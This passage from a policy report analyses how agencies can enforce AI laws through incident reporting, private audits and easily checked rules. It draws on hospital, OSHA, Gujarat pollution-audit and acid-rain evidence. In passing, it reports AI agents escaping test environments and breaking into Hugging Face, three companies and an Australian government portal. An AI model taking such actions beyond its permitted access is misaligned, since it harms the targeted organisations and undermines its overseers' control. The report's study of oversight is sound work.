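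Scannell's argument fits the words of the exemption better. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission's second argument may be stronger. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A developer must assess and reduce the risks from models it already has on the EU market, and an escape could be evidence that it did this badly. KQED reports that the Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exemption would be harder to invoke for that model.

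If the Commission loses this argument, developers will have no duty to tell the EU about the kind of incident that has caused the most alarm. GovAI recommends that the reporting rules explicitly cover training, evaluation and internal use, which would settle the question without relying on the courts.

### How much other reporting systems miss

Older reporting duties give some idea of how many AI incidents will go unreported. Measuring underreporting requires finding events through another source and checking which ones appear in the reporting system.

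For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had doctors read the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and identify cases of harm from medical care. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident systems contained those cases. The systems had captured an estimated 14%. In 61% of cases, staff had not considered the event reportable, and in another 25%, they normally reported that kind of event but had not done so this time.

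*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018 and found that hospitals had missed 49% of harm events. Part of the improvement may come from differences in how the two reviews defined capturing an event. Staff still often failed to recognize an event as harm they should record. These systems are internal to each hospital, so nurses and doctors were failing to report harm to their own managers, which is presumably easier than reporting it to a regulator.

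Since January 2015, US employers have had to tell OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within 24 hours when a work accident leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year. OSHA's review, *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016), compared the reports with injury claims from state workers' compensation programmes and estimated that employers might have failed to report half or more of these injuries. The estimate is rough, but vague definitions cannot explain most of the underreporting, because an amputation is much easier to recognise than a "serious incident" involving AI. OSHA suspected that many smaller employers did not know about the rule.

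Even deaths go unreported. A federal law requires states that receive certain justice grants to report everyone who dies in custody or during an arrest. In *Deaths in Custody* (2022), the Government Accountability Office compared the Justice Department's records for fiscal year 2021 with public sources. The federal data were missing 341 prison deaths that appeared on states' own websites and 649 arrest-related deaths listed in a public database. Of the records states submitted, 70% lacked at least one required item. At the time of the report, the department had not used its power to cut a state's grant by up to 10% for failing to report.

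AI developers could do better than these organisations because only a few are at the frontier, their computers log most of what their agents do, and journalists and researchers watch them closely. But a developer that reports an incident may face an investigation, a lawsuit and bad publicity. The EU's reporting template says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop anyone from suing. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

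The hospital figures may be the best guide to incident reporting for high-risk uses of AI, where many people have to recognise ambiguous harms during their ordinary work. It would not be surprising if half of those incidents went unreported.

### Sorting and investigating with too few staff

Suppose 40 reports reach an agency each month and its staff can close 30. The queue grows by ten a month, so after a year 120 reports are waiting. If staff take them in order, a new report waits

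120 / 30 = 4 months

before anyone deals with it. Commission guidance on high-risk systems describes incident reports as a means of early warning as well as accountability, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A four-month wait might do little harm to a penalty case, but it would make the report useless as a warning.

The agency could hire a third more staff. If it can't, it has three other ways to reduce the delay.

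| Approach | Reports waiting after a year | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 4 months |
| Narrower definition, with 15 fewer reports a month | None | Little or none |
| Automatic sorting, with ten urgent reports a month handled first | 120 | Days if urgent, 6 months if not |
| Companies investigate 20 of the 40 themselves | None, if their work is good enough | Little or none |

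A narrower definition of a reportable incident that cut reports from 40 a month to 25 might only stop the queue from growing. The reports that disappear are likely to be the minor ones, which take less time. If half of all reports are minor and each takes half as long as a serious one, dropping 15 minor reports saves only as much work as dropping ten average ones. The agency would also lose 180 reports a year, including near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm. GovAI wants the rules to include near misses because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Even if the agency could handle five more reports a month than it received, it would take two years to clear a backlog of 120.

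Automatic sorting does not reduce the total work. Staff handle the ten urgent reports at once and have time for only 20 of the other 30, so the queue still reaches 120 and a non-urgent report waits six months. That is a good trade if the software sorts correctly. If it misses two of the ten urgent reports each month, 24 a year end up in the slow queue, where they wait more than five months, compared with four under first-come, first-served.

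The software also has only the report's text to work from. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that automatically classifies news about AI. In August 2026 it labelled an article on models that had escaped from test environments a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the article mentioned no actual harm (OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026)). By then, the break-in at Hugging Face had already happened. A company that wanted little attention could word its report to produce the same error. Staff could limit the damage by reading a random sample of the low-priority reports.

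The third approach is for the company to investigate itself and the agency to review its findings. If a review takes a third as long as a full investigation, 20 reviews and 20 full investigations take about as much time as 27 full investigations, which the agency can manage. But if one in four of the companies' investigations is so poor that agency staff have to redo it, the workload rises to almost 32, and a queue starts to form again.

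OSHA responded to most of the severe injuries that employers reported in 2015 by asking the employer to find and fix the cause, instead of sending an inspector. This let the agency respond to far more injuries than it could have inspected. However, the Labor Department's inspector general found in 2018 that OSHA often closed such cases without enough evidence that the employer had removed the hazard.

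A company can also decide what its investigation leaves out. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examine the Hugging Face incident, but Mission Local reports that they could look at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their report was informative, and few agencies could have produced its technical findings, but it did not address what the company knew and when, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

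A company's investigation of its own incident can also delay the first report. When one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government health statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government. It later apologised for not sharing its findings until its internal investigation was complete. A rule can prevent this by requiring a short initial notice within days and a full account later.

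### Warning others

Other companies can learn from an investigation of one developer's incident only if they hear about it. Hospitals often failed to learn even from their own reports. Staff had reported 40 of the 293 cases of harm in the inspector general's 2012 review. Hospitals had investigated 28, and five had led to a change in policy or practice.

AI reporting laws do little to spread lessons from incidents. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share these lessons across the industry. California's annual summary will be anonymised and could appear up to a year after an incident, too late to help a developer whose tests have the same weakness. Public announcements are not a reliable substitute. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test at an outside laboratory,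 and did so because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a private agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It found that how the companies use the agreement is unclear. The arrangement may work well, but it leaves out potential victims such as Hugging Face and RubyGems, which do not build frontier models and are the kind of organisation that most needs a warning.

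An agency could issue a warning with very few staff and before deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It would need to describe the weakness and remove confidential details, which takes far less time than proving a breach.

### Whether reports save an agency work

Supporters of incident reporting argue that it reduces the work of a weak agency, because companies find and report the problems. This argument is strong where the agency could not have found the problems itself. OSHA can visit so few workplaces that it would have missed most of the 10,388 severe injuries without the 2015 rule. The EU AI Office has no permanent presence inside developers' offices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams there (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026), but that would quickly use up scarce specialists.

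There is also a lot of truth in the opposing claim that reporting only moves the bottleneck from finding incidents to investigating them. OpenAI's notice about one incident helped the AI Office know where to look, but the office still had to send formal questions, assess the answers and defend its legal authority. Four months later, it had not decided whether to open proceedings.

Which claim is closer to the truth depends on the companies involved. There is no sign so far that agencies receive more reports from frontier developers than they can read. The obstacle comes earlier, when a developer decides whether an event counts as an incident, and a broader definition would help more than extra staff. But from December 2027, thousands of companies with high-risk systems may have to report to national authorities, some of which have no AI specialists, and queues like the one in the example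 could form within months.

Reporting rules also give agencies the job of finding incidents that companies did not report. The hospital, workplace and custody studies all relied on a second source, such as medical records, insurance claims or official websites. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) suggests adding voluntary and public reports to the mandatory ones as a second source for AI, and having an independent agency investigate serious cases. Complaints from organisations that an AI agent has attacked would be particularly useful, because an agency could compare them with developers' reports. Whistleblowers could reveal events that never left a developer's own systems.

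The more missing reports an agency obtains, the longer its queue becomes. If the 40 monthly reports in the example covered only half of all incidents, and the agency persuaded companies to report the rest, 80 would arrive each month. If staff still closed 30 a month, 600 would be waiting after a year, and a new report would wait 20 months. An agency that plans to pursue missing reports therefore needs its sorting procedure and investigators in place first.

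## Audit rules

Under an incident reporting rule, the agency investigates what companies report. Under an audit rule, a private auditor does much of the investigating, and the audited company usually pays. The agency gets the work of specialists it could not recruit or afford. If a law required annual audits of 1,000 companies and each audit took 40 hours, an agency that did the audits itself would need about 25 full-time specialists. When the companies pay for private audits, none of that cost appears in the agency's budget. The drawback is that the auditor's customer is the company, which wants a good result.

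### What an audit needs

An auditor needs criteria to test a system against. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) argues that these should be public, and precise enough for an auditor to reach a clear opinion from evidence they can obtain. "The software must be fair" is too vague. Most of the team work for BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits, so they know the practical problems but would also gain from more audit laws. Precise criteria alone don't make an audit informative. New York City's hiring law specifies its calculation exactly, but the published audits reveal little about bias.

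Auditors also need access to the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) concludes that they should have at least black-box access, which means they can submit any input and see the output without seeing how the software works. This protects trade secrets, and the same test works on many different products. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, which shows why auditors need to choose the inputs. Suppose hiring software accepts 52% of one group and 41.6% of another, an impact ratio of 0.8. An auditor who submits 200 test applications from each group, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly flagging fair software, would detect the difference only about 55% of the time. With 800 from each group, the figure is about 99%. Black-box access lets an auditor submit the extra applications at very little cost, but an auditor who receives only last year's hiring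 records can't add to them.

A statistical test also needs a starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that the software is fair until the data show otherwise, a company with too little data will nearly always pass. A law could reverse the presumption and require the company to produce enough evidence that it complies.

Auditors with only black-box access cannot tell whether a developer follows good practice, which is much of what the laws on frontier models regulate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore defines an audit of a frontier developer as one with "deep, secure access to non-public information". It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that could withstand deception. It also finds that even the best outside assessments today lack features standard in older industries. At present developers mostly set the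 terms of these assessments, as OpenAI did when outside researchers examined the Hugging Face break-in. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

Good access does not help if the evidence was never collected or no longer exists. Auditors of hiring software often did not know applicants' race or sex, and a developer may delete an agent's logs before anyone asks for them.

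Auditor independence is hard to define. Most audit laws let a company hire its own auditor, as long as the auditor has no other stake in the result. Lam and colleagues think this can work with strict safeguards. They list several that others have suggested, including bans on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government select the auditor.

Finally, someone has to read the audit report and be able to act on it. Lam and colleagues note that most audits of algorithms stay private, often because the client insists on confidentiality. Even a report that reaches the regulator may go unread. In Gujarat, the environmental regulator trusted its private auditors so little that it reviewed their reports mostly as a formality. Industry then went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator did not follow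 them up.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

The best available experiment on auditors' independence took place within Gujarat's audit system. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit, for which the auditor measures pollution on three visits. The plant chose and paid the audit firm, although the other rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

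In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they judged subject to the audit rule, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement.

| | Usual system | New system |
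|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that affected auditors | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineering colleges measured a sample of those plants, 59% of readings were over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings, so wrong guesses alone don't explain the gap. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

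The new system cut such false reports by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator mostly reserved harsh penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases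 where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under one half.

The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is borderline significant. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

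The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but their timing was not random. Re-checkers might also start colluding with auditors over a longer period. The changes also did not get more plants to submit audits, and about 30% submitted none in a given year under either system.

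Even so, the new audit system compares well with hiring more inspectors. In the same team's inspection experiment, which ran in Gujarat at the same time, doubling inspections did not significantly reduce average emissions. The audit system cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300.

### Why a few re-checks went a long way

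The re-checkers repeated only one reading in five. This was enough to worry auditors because each auditor files many readings. If the state re-checks a random share *r* of audits, an auditor who falsifies *n* of them escapes every re-check with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

At a 20% re-check rate, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 11% chance of escaping detection. Much lower rates can also work. In the earlier example, an agency could investigate 250 of 20,000 employers a year, so each had a 1.25% chance of a visit. Suppose instead that 50 audit firms each audit 400 of those employers, and the agency uses its 250 investigations to re-check audits. With the same staff, the agency now watches 50 audit firms instead of 20,000 employers, and a firm that falsifies a quarter of its audits has a 72% chance of having at least one false audit re-checked within the year.

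The threat works only if the audit firm stands to lose something large, such as its permission to audit anyone. The state must also do at least some re-checks. Duflo and colleagues expect that without monitoring, auditors would simply keep any extra pay or return some of it to their clients.

Re-checking AI audits is easiest where a second auditor should get the same answer. Recalculating an impact ratio from the same applicant data takes little judgement. The Gujarat re-checkers had a similar advantage, because they measured the same pollutants with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor. But two honest experts could easily disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against theft are adequate, and then the re-check would not show whether the first audit was sound.

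Random re-checks also make less sense for frontier models, because an agency that oversees ten developers can check every audit. Auditors may face more pressure to please these developers, since an auditor with ten equally valuable potential clients loses a tenth of its possible business by offending one. Randomly assigning auditors every year could waste time, because a new auditor would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex businesses. They also note that each auditor has more reputation to protect in a market with a few large auditors, though American experience suggests that this isn't enough by itself.

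### Audits of online platforms and high-risk AI in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, covering their duties under the act. The platform hires the auditor, as in Gujarat's usual system, though the clients are wealthier. A platform can keep the same auditor for up to ten years in a row, according to Cen and Alur, compared with three in Gujarat. Fines for violating the act are far larger than in Gujarat, at up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

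Some of the audited duties also lack a clear standard. For example, platforms must assess the "systemic risks" their services create. An auditor can easily confirm that an assessment exists but will find it much harder to judge its quality.

The case against X suggests that these audits do not save the European Commission much work when a platform resists. X had to undergo audits during the Commission's two-year investigation, yet the Commission still had to demand documents and technical access. This is only one case, and X was unusually hostile. Audits may have led other platforms to fix problems before the Commission noticed them, but outsiders would find this hard to see.

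The EU AI Act gives the state more control over who can audit. Each country's notifying authority examines conformity assessment bodies and designates them as "notified bodies", which assess high-risk systems before sale. Marcelin explains that a notified body must be independent of both the developer and the operator of the system, but the developer still chooses and pays it.

Developers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, so notified bodies will never review many high-risk systems. A developer could therefore sell hiring software in the EU without the outside audit that New York City requires of employers. Self-assessment makes the shortage of auditors less severe, but mainly by reducing the number of audits.

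The supply of notified bodies is still a concern for the systems that need them. The 28 notifying authorities in place by September 2026 only appoint these bodies, so their number doesn't indicate how many bodies are available. The late technical standards probably slow appointments too, since an organisation can hardly show that it can apply an unfinished standard. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines in its medical device rules, partly because there were too few notified bodies. A shortage also makes it harder to discipline them, because an authority with only two in its country will hesitate to remove one.

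### American proposals for licensing and assigning auditors

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry to fund audits, and assign an auditor to each one. The government would directly oversee the audit firms. If that oversight included random re-checks, the scheme would have the main parts of the Gujarat package. But the fee is opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a simpler fund that frontier developers would pay into. That would address the problem of developers paying their own auditors, but if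 developers still chose their auditors, they could choose lenient ones.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the earlier discussion draft, under which large developers would undergo two audits a year by state-licensed "independent verification organizations". Illinois's SB 315 also calls for third-party audits of frontier developers, but the federal draft goes much further and also shields the verifiers from liability. That shield might attract new firms to a market that has not yet appeared at scale, according to *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for such verifiers. But it would also give verifiers less reason to be careful, so the licensing authority would have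 to be stricter.

States have been considering voluntary schemes. California's SB 813 would have created certification panels that companies could choose to use, but it stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, was amending it in June 2026 to work with a second bill, AB 1405. Companies would join such a scheme partly for legal protection, the terms of which are still being negotiated. The Virginia General Assembly was more cautious. In *Chapter 426*, it told a commission to study independent verification and, if the commission favours it, to examine whether the state's IT agency or another agency could run a licensing scheme. Few other proposals begin with a study of whether an agency could do the job.

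Singapore has gone further in practice. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* describes a programme that accredits testing firms and introduces them to potential customers.

The sharpest dispute concerns a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. It would require independent evaluators to assess developers' models and register with the Commerce Department. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and that the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Evaluators would not need a licence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves and that the department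 could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI objected that auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Audit prices in Gujarat support Bullock's argument. Plants there paid less for audits than honest audits cost to carry out, even though auditors had to be certified. Anthropic's draft would forbid paying for a good result, but evaluators would still know that a dissatisfied developer could hire someone else the next year. And if the Commerce Department caught an evaluator filing a false report, there would be no licence to revoke, so re-checks would be a much weaker deterrent.

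The draft also falls short of what Anthropic had proposed in public. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the company's June framework called for standards, licensing and pooled funding for evaluators. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Cimino promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and, in Hashim's account, suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

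### Whether anyone can audit an advanced model yet

Licensing auditors achieves little if nobody knows what a competent auditor should do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It is also hard to predict how people will use a model, and experts disagree about the main risks and how they might arise. On this view, an auditor who certified a model as safe would be guessing, and the certificate could do harm because regulators and customers might rely on it. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people.

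An auditor can find out whether a developer did what it promised without knowing whether its model is safe. Lam and colleagues distinguish testing a system directly from checking the company's own tests and procedures. An auditor checking procedures could ask whether the developer ran every test in its published safety plan before release, who saw the results, and whether a manager overruled a bad one. Auditors can already answer these questions from records and interviews. California already makes large developers publish their safety practices, and New York will do so from January 2027, so the auditor would have a text to check against. Financial auditors similarly confirm that a company's accounts follow the rules, without promising that it will make a profit.

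Under this approach, a developer can pass an audit by following a poor plan, and the audit might even encourage it to promise less. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want more. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls the bill's proposed audit "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the acceptable level of risk. Testing the products is a better goal, but AI testers lack the shared definition of failure that car testers have.

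Legislators therefore have good reason not to let auditors certify advanced models as safe while the tests are immature, but they need not postpone audits altogether. They could require audits of procedures now, set minimum contents for every safety plan, and add direct tests as methods improve. They would also learn from the early audits which promises developers find hard to keep.

### What the agency still has to do

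A private auditor cannot decide which companies need an audit, license itself or punish a company that fails one. Suppose again that a law covers 1,000 companies and that a full audit takes 40 hours. The table shows the agency's estimated yearly work if it re-checks 5% of audits and one company in ten turns out to be in breach.

| Task | Cases | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that each company filed an audit | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
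| Repeat a random sample of audits | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Follow up reported breaches | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 4,500 |

This is work for about three people, while carrying out the audits would take 25. The hours are guesses, and they leave out writing the standard, licensing audit firms and dealing with companies that go to court. The agency must also start with a list of the 1,000 companies, and New York City has no such list for hiring software.

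At least one of the three has to be able to do an audit personally, or the agency has to pay another independent body to repeat audits, as in Gujarat. NTIA, a branch of the US Commerce Department, similarly recommends in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* that the federal government build the capacity to evaluate AI systems itself as a backstop for private auditors. For frontier developers, the agency needs at least a small team of specialists who can read every audit and question the people who wrote it. The EU AI Office's safety unit is probably large enough for that, even if it is too small to test every model.

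Better audits will also give the agency more work. If auditors become honest and report breaches at 500 companies instead of 100, following them up will take 10,000 hours instead of 2,000, and the agency will need about eight people. If it still has three, it won't follow up on most of the reported breaches, and those companies will have as little reason to change as the Gujarat plants that were only slightly over the limit.

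## Rules that are cheap to check

An agency can follow up more breaches if each one takes less time to find and prove, and that time is largely set by the people who write the rule. Giles (2022), who ran enforcement at the EPA from 2009 to 2017, argues in *Next Generation Compliance* that compliance depends more on how a rule is written than on later enforcement.

Giles finds that, for most federal environmental rules with available data, at least a quarter of facilities have serious violations. For many of the rules that matter most to health, the rate among large facilities is 50% to 70% or higher. When she asked people in the field to guess the rate of serious violations, they usually said 5% to 10%. While still at the EPA, Giles (2013) wrote that federal and state enforcers "cannot effectively police millions of regulated facilities".

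Her remedy is to make compliance the default. Coglianese explains the idea with speed limits in *Step Aside Chester Bowles*, a review of the book. A speed bump slows drivers even when no police officer is there, while a sign slows them only if they expect a ticket. Taken literally, the remedy makes little sense, since nobody would need a rule that companies found it easiest to follow anyway.

### Two rules for the same power stations

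Giles's best evidence comes from American coal-fired power stations, which were subject to two air pollution rules with opposite results.

The Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, capped power stations' total emissions of sulphur dioxide. The EPA issued allowances that companies could trade, and at the end of the year a company needed one allowance for every ton it had emitted. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and companies filed the data electronically every quarter in a standard format that let software flag gaps and inconsistencies. A company without enough allowances automatically owed a penalty higher than the price of the missing allowances.

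If a monitor failed, the company had to report an assumed figure that was probably well above its real emissions. For example, if a station emitted 1,000 tons in a month, the assumed figure was 1,500 tons and allowances cost $200 a ton, the company would have to pay $100,000 for extra allowances that month. This gave companies a good reason to repair monitors quickly.

Giles reports that more than 99% of companies complied, with very little enforcement. EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) gives a compliance rate of 100% for 2021 and puts emissions 94% below their 1990 level, though the decline of coal probably explains part of that fall. Checking compliance was simple, but it relied on complicated rules. Federal regulations (eCFR) cover how companies must install, certify, operate and maintain the monitors, and the EPA added hundreds of pages of guidance.

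The other rule, New Source Review, required the owner of an old power station to install modern pollution controls if it "modified" the station. Routine maintenance did not count as modification. The owner decided whether its work was maintenance or modification, and did not have to tell the government or keep records of the changes. The controls often cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The EPA eventually sued 16 of the 25 largest coal-fired power companies for violating the Clean Air Act, and an environmental group sued two more. Government lawyers worked on these cases for two decades.

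New York City's hiring law gives employers a similar freedom to decide whether it covers them.

### How much the favourable conditions mattered

The two rules covered many of the same companies, so a difference in corporate culture cannot explain the results. But the cost of complying differed. Under the Acid Rain Program, a company could install controls, burn cleaner coal or buy allowances, whichever was cheapest. New Source Review often left it with only the expensive option. More companies would probably have obeyed even a badly written rule if obeying had been cheap.

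Giles acknowledges that luck helped, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. But Burtraw and Swift (1996) credit the programme's flexible design with encouraging investment in railways, so the programme itself may have caused some of the fall in transport costs.

Power stations were also large, sophisticated and alike. California tried a similar trading scheme, RECLAIM, on a more varied group of polluters. It had continuous monitors, electronic reports and harsh assumptions for missing data, but no automatic penalties. The state ended up auditing every facility on site each year and pursuing violators case by case. Equipment failures and an electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001 also caused problems, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

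The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is a closer model for AI laws because it only requires about 8,000 facilities in many industries to report their emissions, not to limit them. The online form rejects incomplete reports. EPA staff contact facilities that seem to be missing, and the agency names those that stop reporting without a valid reason. Giles puts the violation rate below 2%. That figure compares the facilities the EPA has flagged with those that report, so it leaves out any that never reported and the EPA never found. Even so, it suggests that a well-designed reporting requirement can work across very different businesses.

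Giles's case studies are good evidence that a rule can make violations so hard to detect that even determined enforcers need decades to deal with them. They do not prove that design generally matters more than enforcement, because she chose them to support an argument, and another of her examples of success, the upgrading of sewage plants, had about $61 billion in federal funding.

### Five design choices

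A bright-line scope uses a number or a simple fact, rather than a phrase such as "substantially assists", to define who a law covers. It saves the agency from arguing about who is covered, especially if someone outside the company already records the number. California and New York use annual revenue above $500 million, which officials can look up in a company's accounts. A threshold based on training computation is harder to check, because usually only the developer knows how much it used. A law could cover any developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million last year. Any such line covers some harmless companies and misses some dangerous ones.

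A universal filing duty requires every company in a class to file something, even if only a signed statement that it has nothing to report. This prevents null compliance, because a missing filing is always a breach. It would also help with incident reports if the law required that "Each quarter, every covered developer shall list its reportable incidents or certify that it had none." Companies would do most of the extra work. If 20,000 employers each spent half an hour a year on a form, they would use 10,000 hours, about the annual hours of six full-time employees.

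If companies file in a central public register that computers can read, officials no longer have to search thousands of websites. The EPA estimated that moving water pollution reports from paper to an electronic system would save the states $24 million a year. A public register also lets outsiders help check compliance. The EPA's public compliance database covers more than 800,000 facilities and receives about 3.5 million queries a year. An AI law could require developers to file training-data summaries in the agency's format, and require the agency to publish them within seven days. But the agency has to build and maintain the system, and a standard format does not guarantee useful content, as hospital price files show.

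Moving duties from deployers to developers can reduce the number of companies an agency has to watch from 20,000 employers to perhaps 50 software vendors. For example, a rule could bar vendors from supplying hiring software until they have registered a bias test of the current version. Vendors could even build the rule into the product, so that the software would not score applicants until the employer entered the number of a current audit. The EPA took a similar approach when American cars were switching to unleaded petrol. It required nozzles for leaded petrol to be too wide for the new cars' tanks, so drivers could hardly use the wrong fuel by mistake. The drawback of regulating vendors is that they do not control what employers do with the scores.

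Fixed penalties for late or missing filings save the agency from negotiating each case. A law could fine a company that files more than 14 days late $1,000, plus $100 for each further day. This will sometimes be harsh on a company that made an honest mistake, so the law needs a quick way to appeal. The consequences of not filing must also be worse than those of reporting a bad result. Under the old federal rule on bacteria in drinking water, a supplier that reported contamination had to warn the public within 14 days, while one that skipped the report faced much milder consequences, and some suppliers chose not to report. An employer with a bad bias audit would be tempted to do the same if the fine for not filing were small and stopped growing.

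### A vague duty rewritten

Suppose a state's law on hiring software reads as follows:

> An employer that uses an automated system to substantially assist hiring decisions must take reasonable steps to test it for bias and must make appropriate information available in a timely manner.

A company's lawyers could dispute "substantially", "reasonable", "appropriate" and "timely", and the agency would have to settle all four before it could prove a breach. With the five design choices, the duty might read:

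> 1. This law covers every employer with 100 or more employees in the state, and every vendor that supplies such an employer with software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. An employer that builds such software for itself also has the duties of a vendor.
> 2. By 31 March each year, every covered employer shall name each such product it used in the previous year, or state that it used none. A senior executive shall sign the statement.
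> 3. By the same date, every vendor shall file a bias test of its current product and a list of its customers in the state. The test shall give the lowest impact ratio that the missing data allow.
> 4. Employers and vendors shall file in the agency's online format. The agency shall publish everything except the customer lists.
> 5. An employer or vendor that has not filed by 14 April owes $1,000, plus $100 for each further day. The penalty for a false statement is $50,000.

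The sentence about missing data borrows from the acid rain rules. In the example from New York City's consumer department, the vendor would have to publish a ratio of 0.51 alongside the usual 0.84, which would give the vendor a reason to collect better data. The requirement would also make some fair products look bad, because applicants can decline to state their race or sex.

Software could compare the filings with the state's payroll records and send a letter to every employer that had not filed. If 1,000 of the 20,000 employers missed the deadline and 200 of those ignored the letter, an official who spent an hour on each of the 200 would need only 200 hours.

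False statements are harder to find, but checking them against vendors' customer lists would expose many of them. The US tax authority relies on the same kind of matching. Taxpayers misreport only about 1% of wages, which employers also report, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. Suppose an employer that admits to using hiring software would face $20,000 a year in fees and legal risk. If the penalty for lying is $50,000 and matching exposes 80% of false statements, the expected penalty is $40,000, so the employer would do better to tell the truth.

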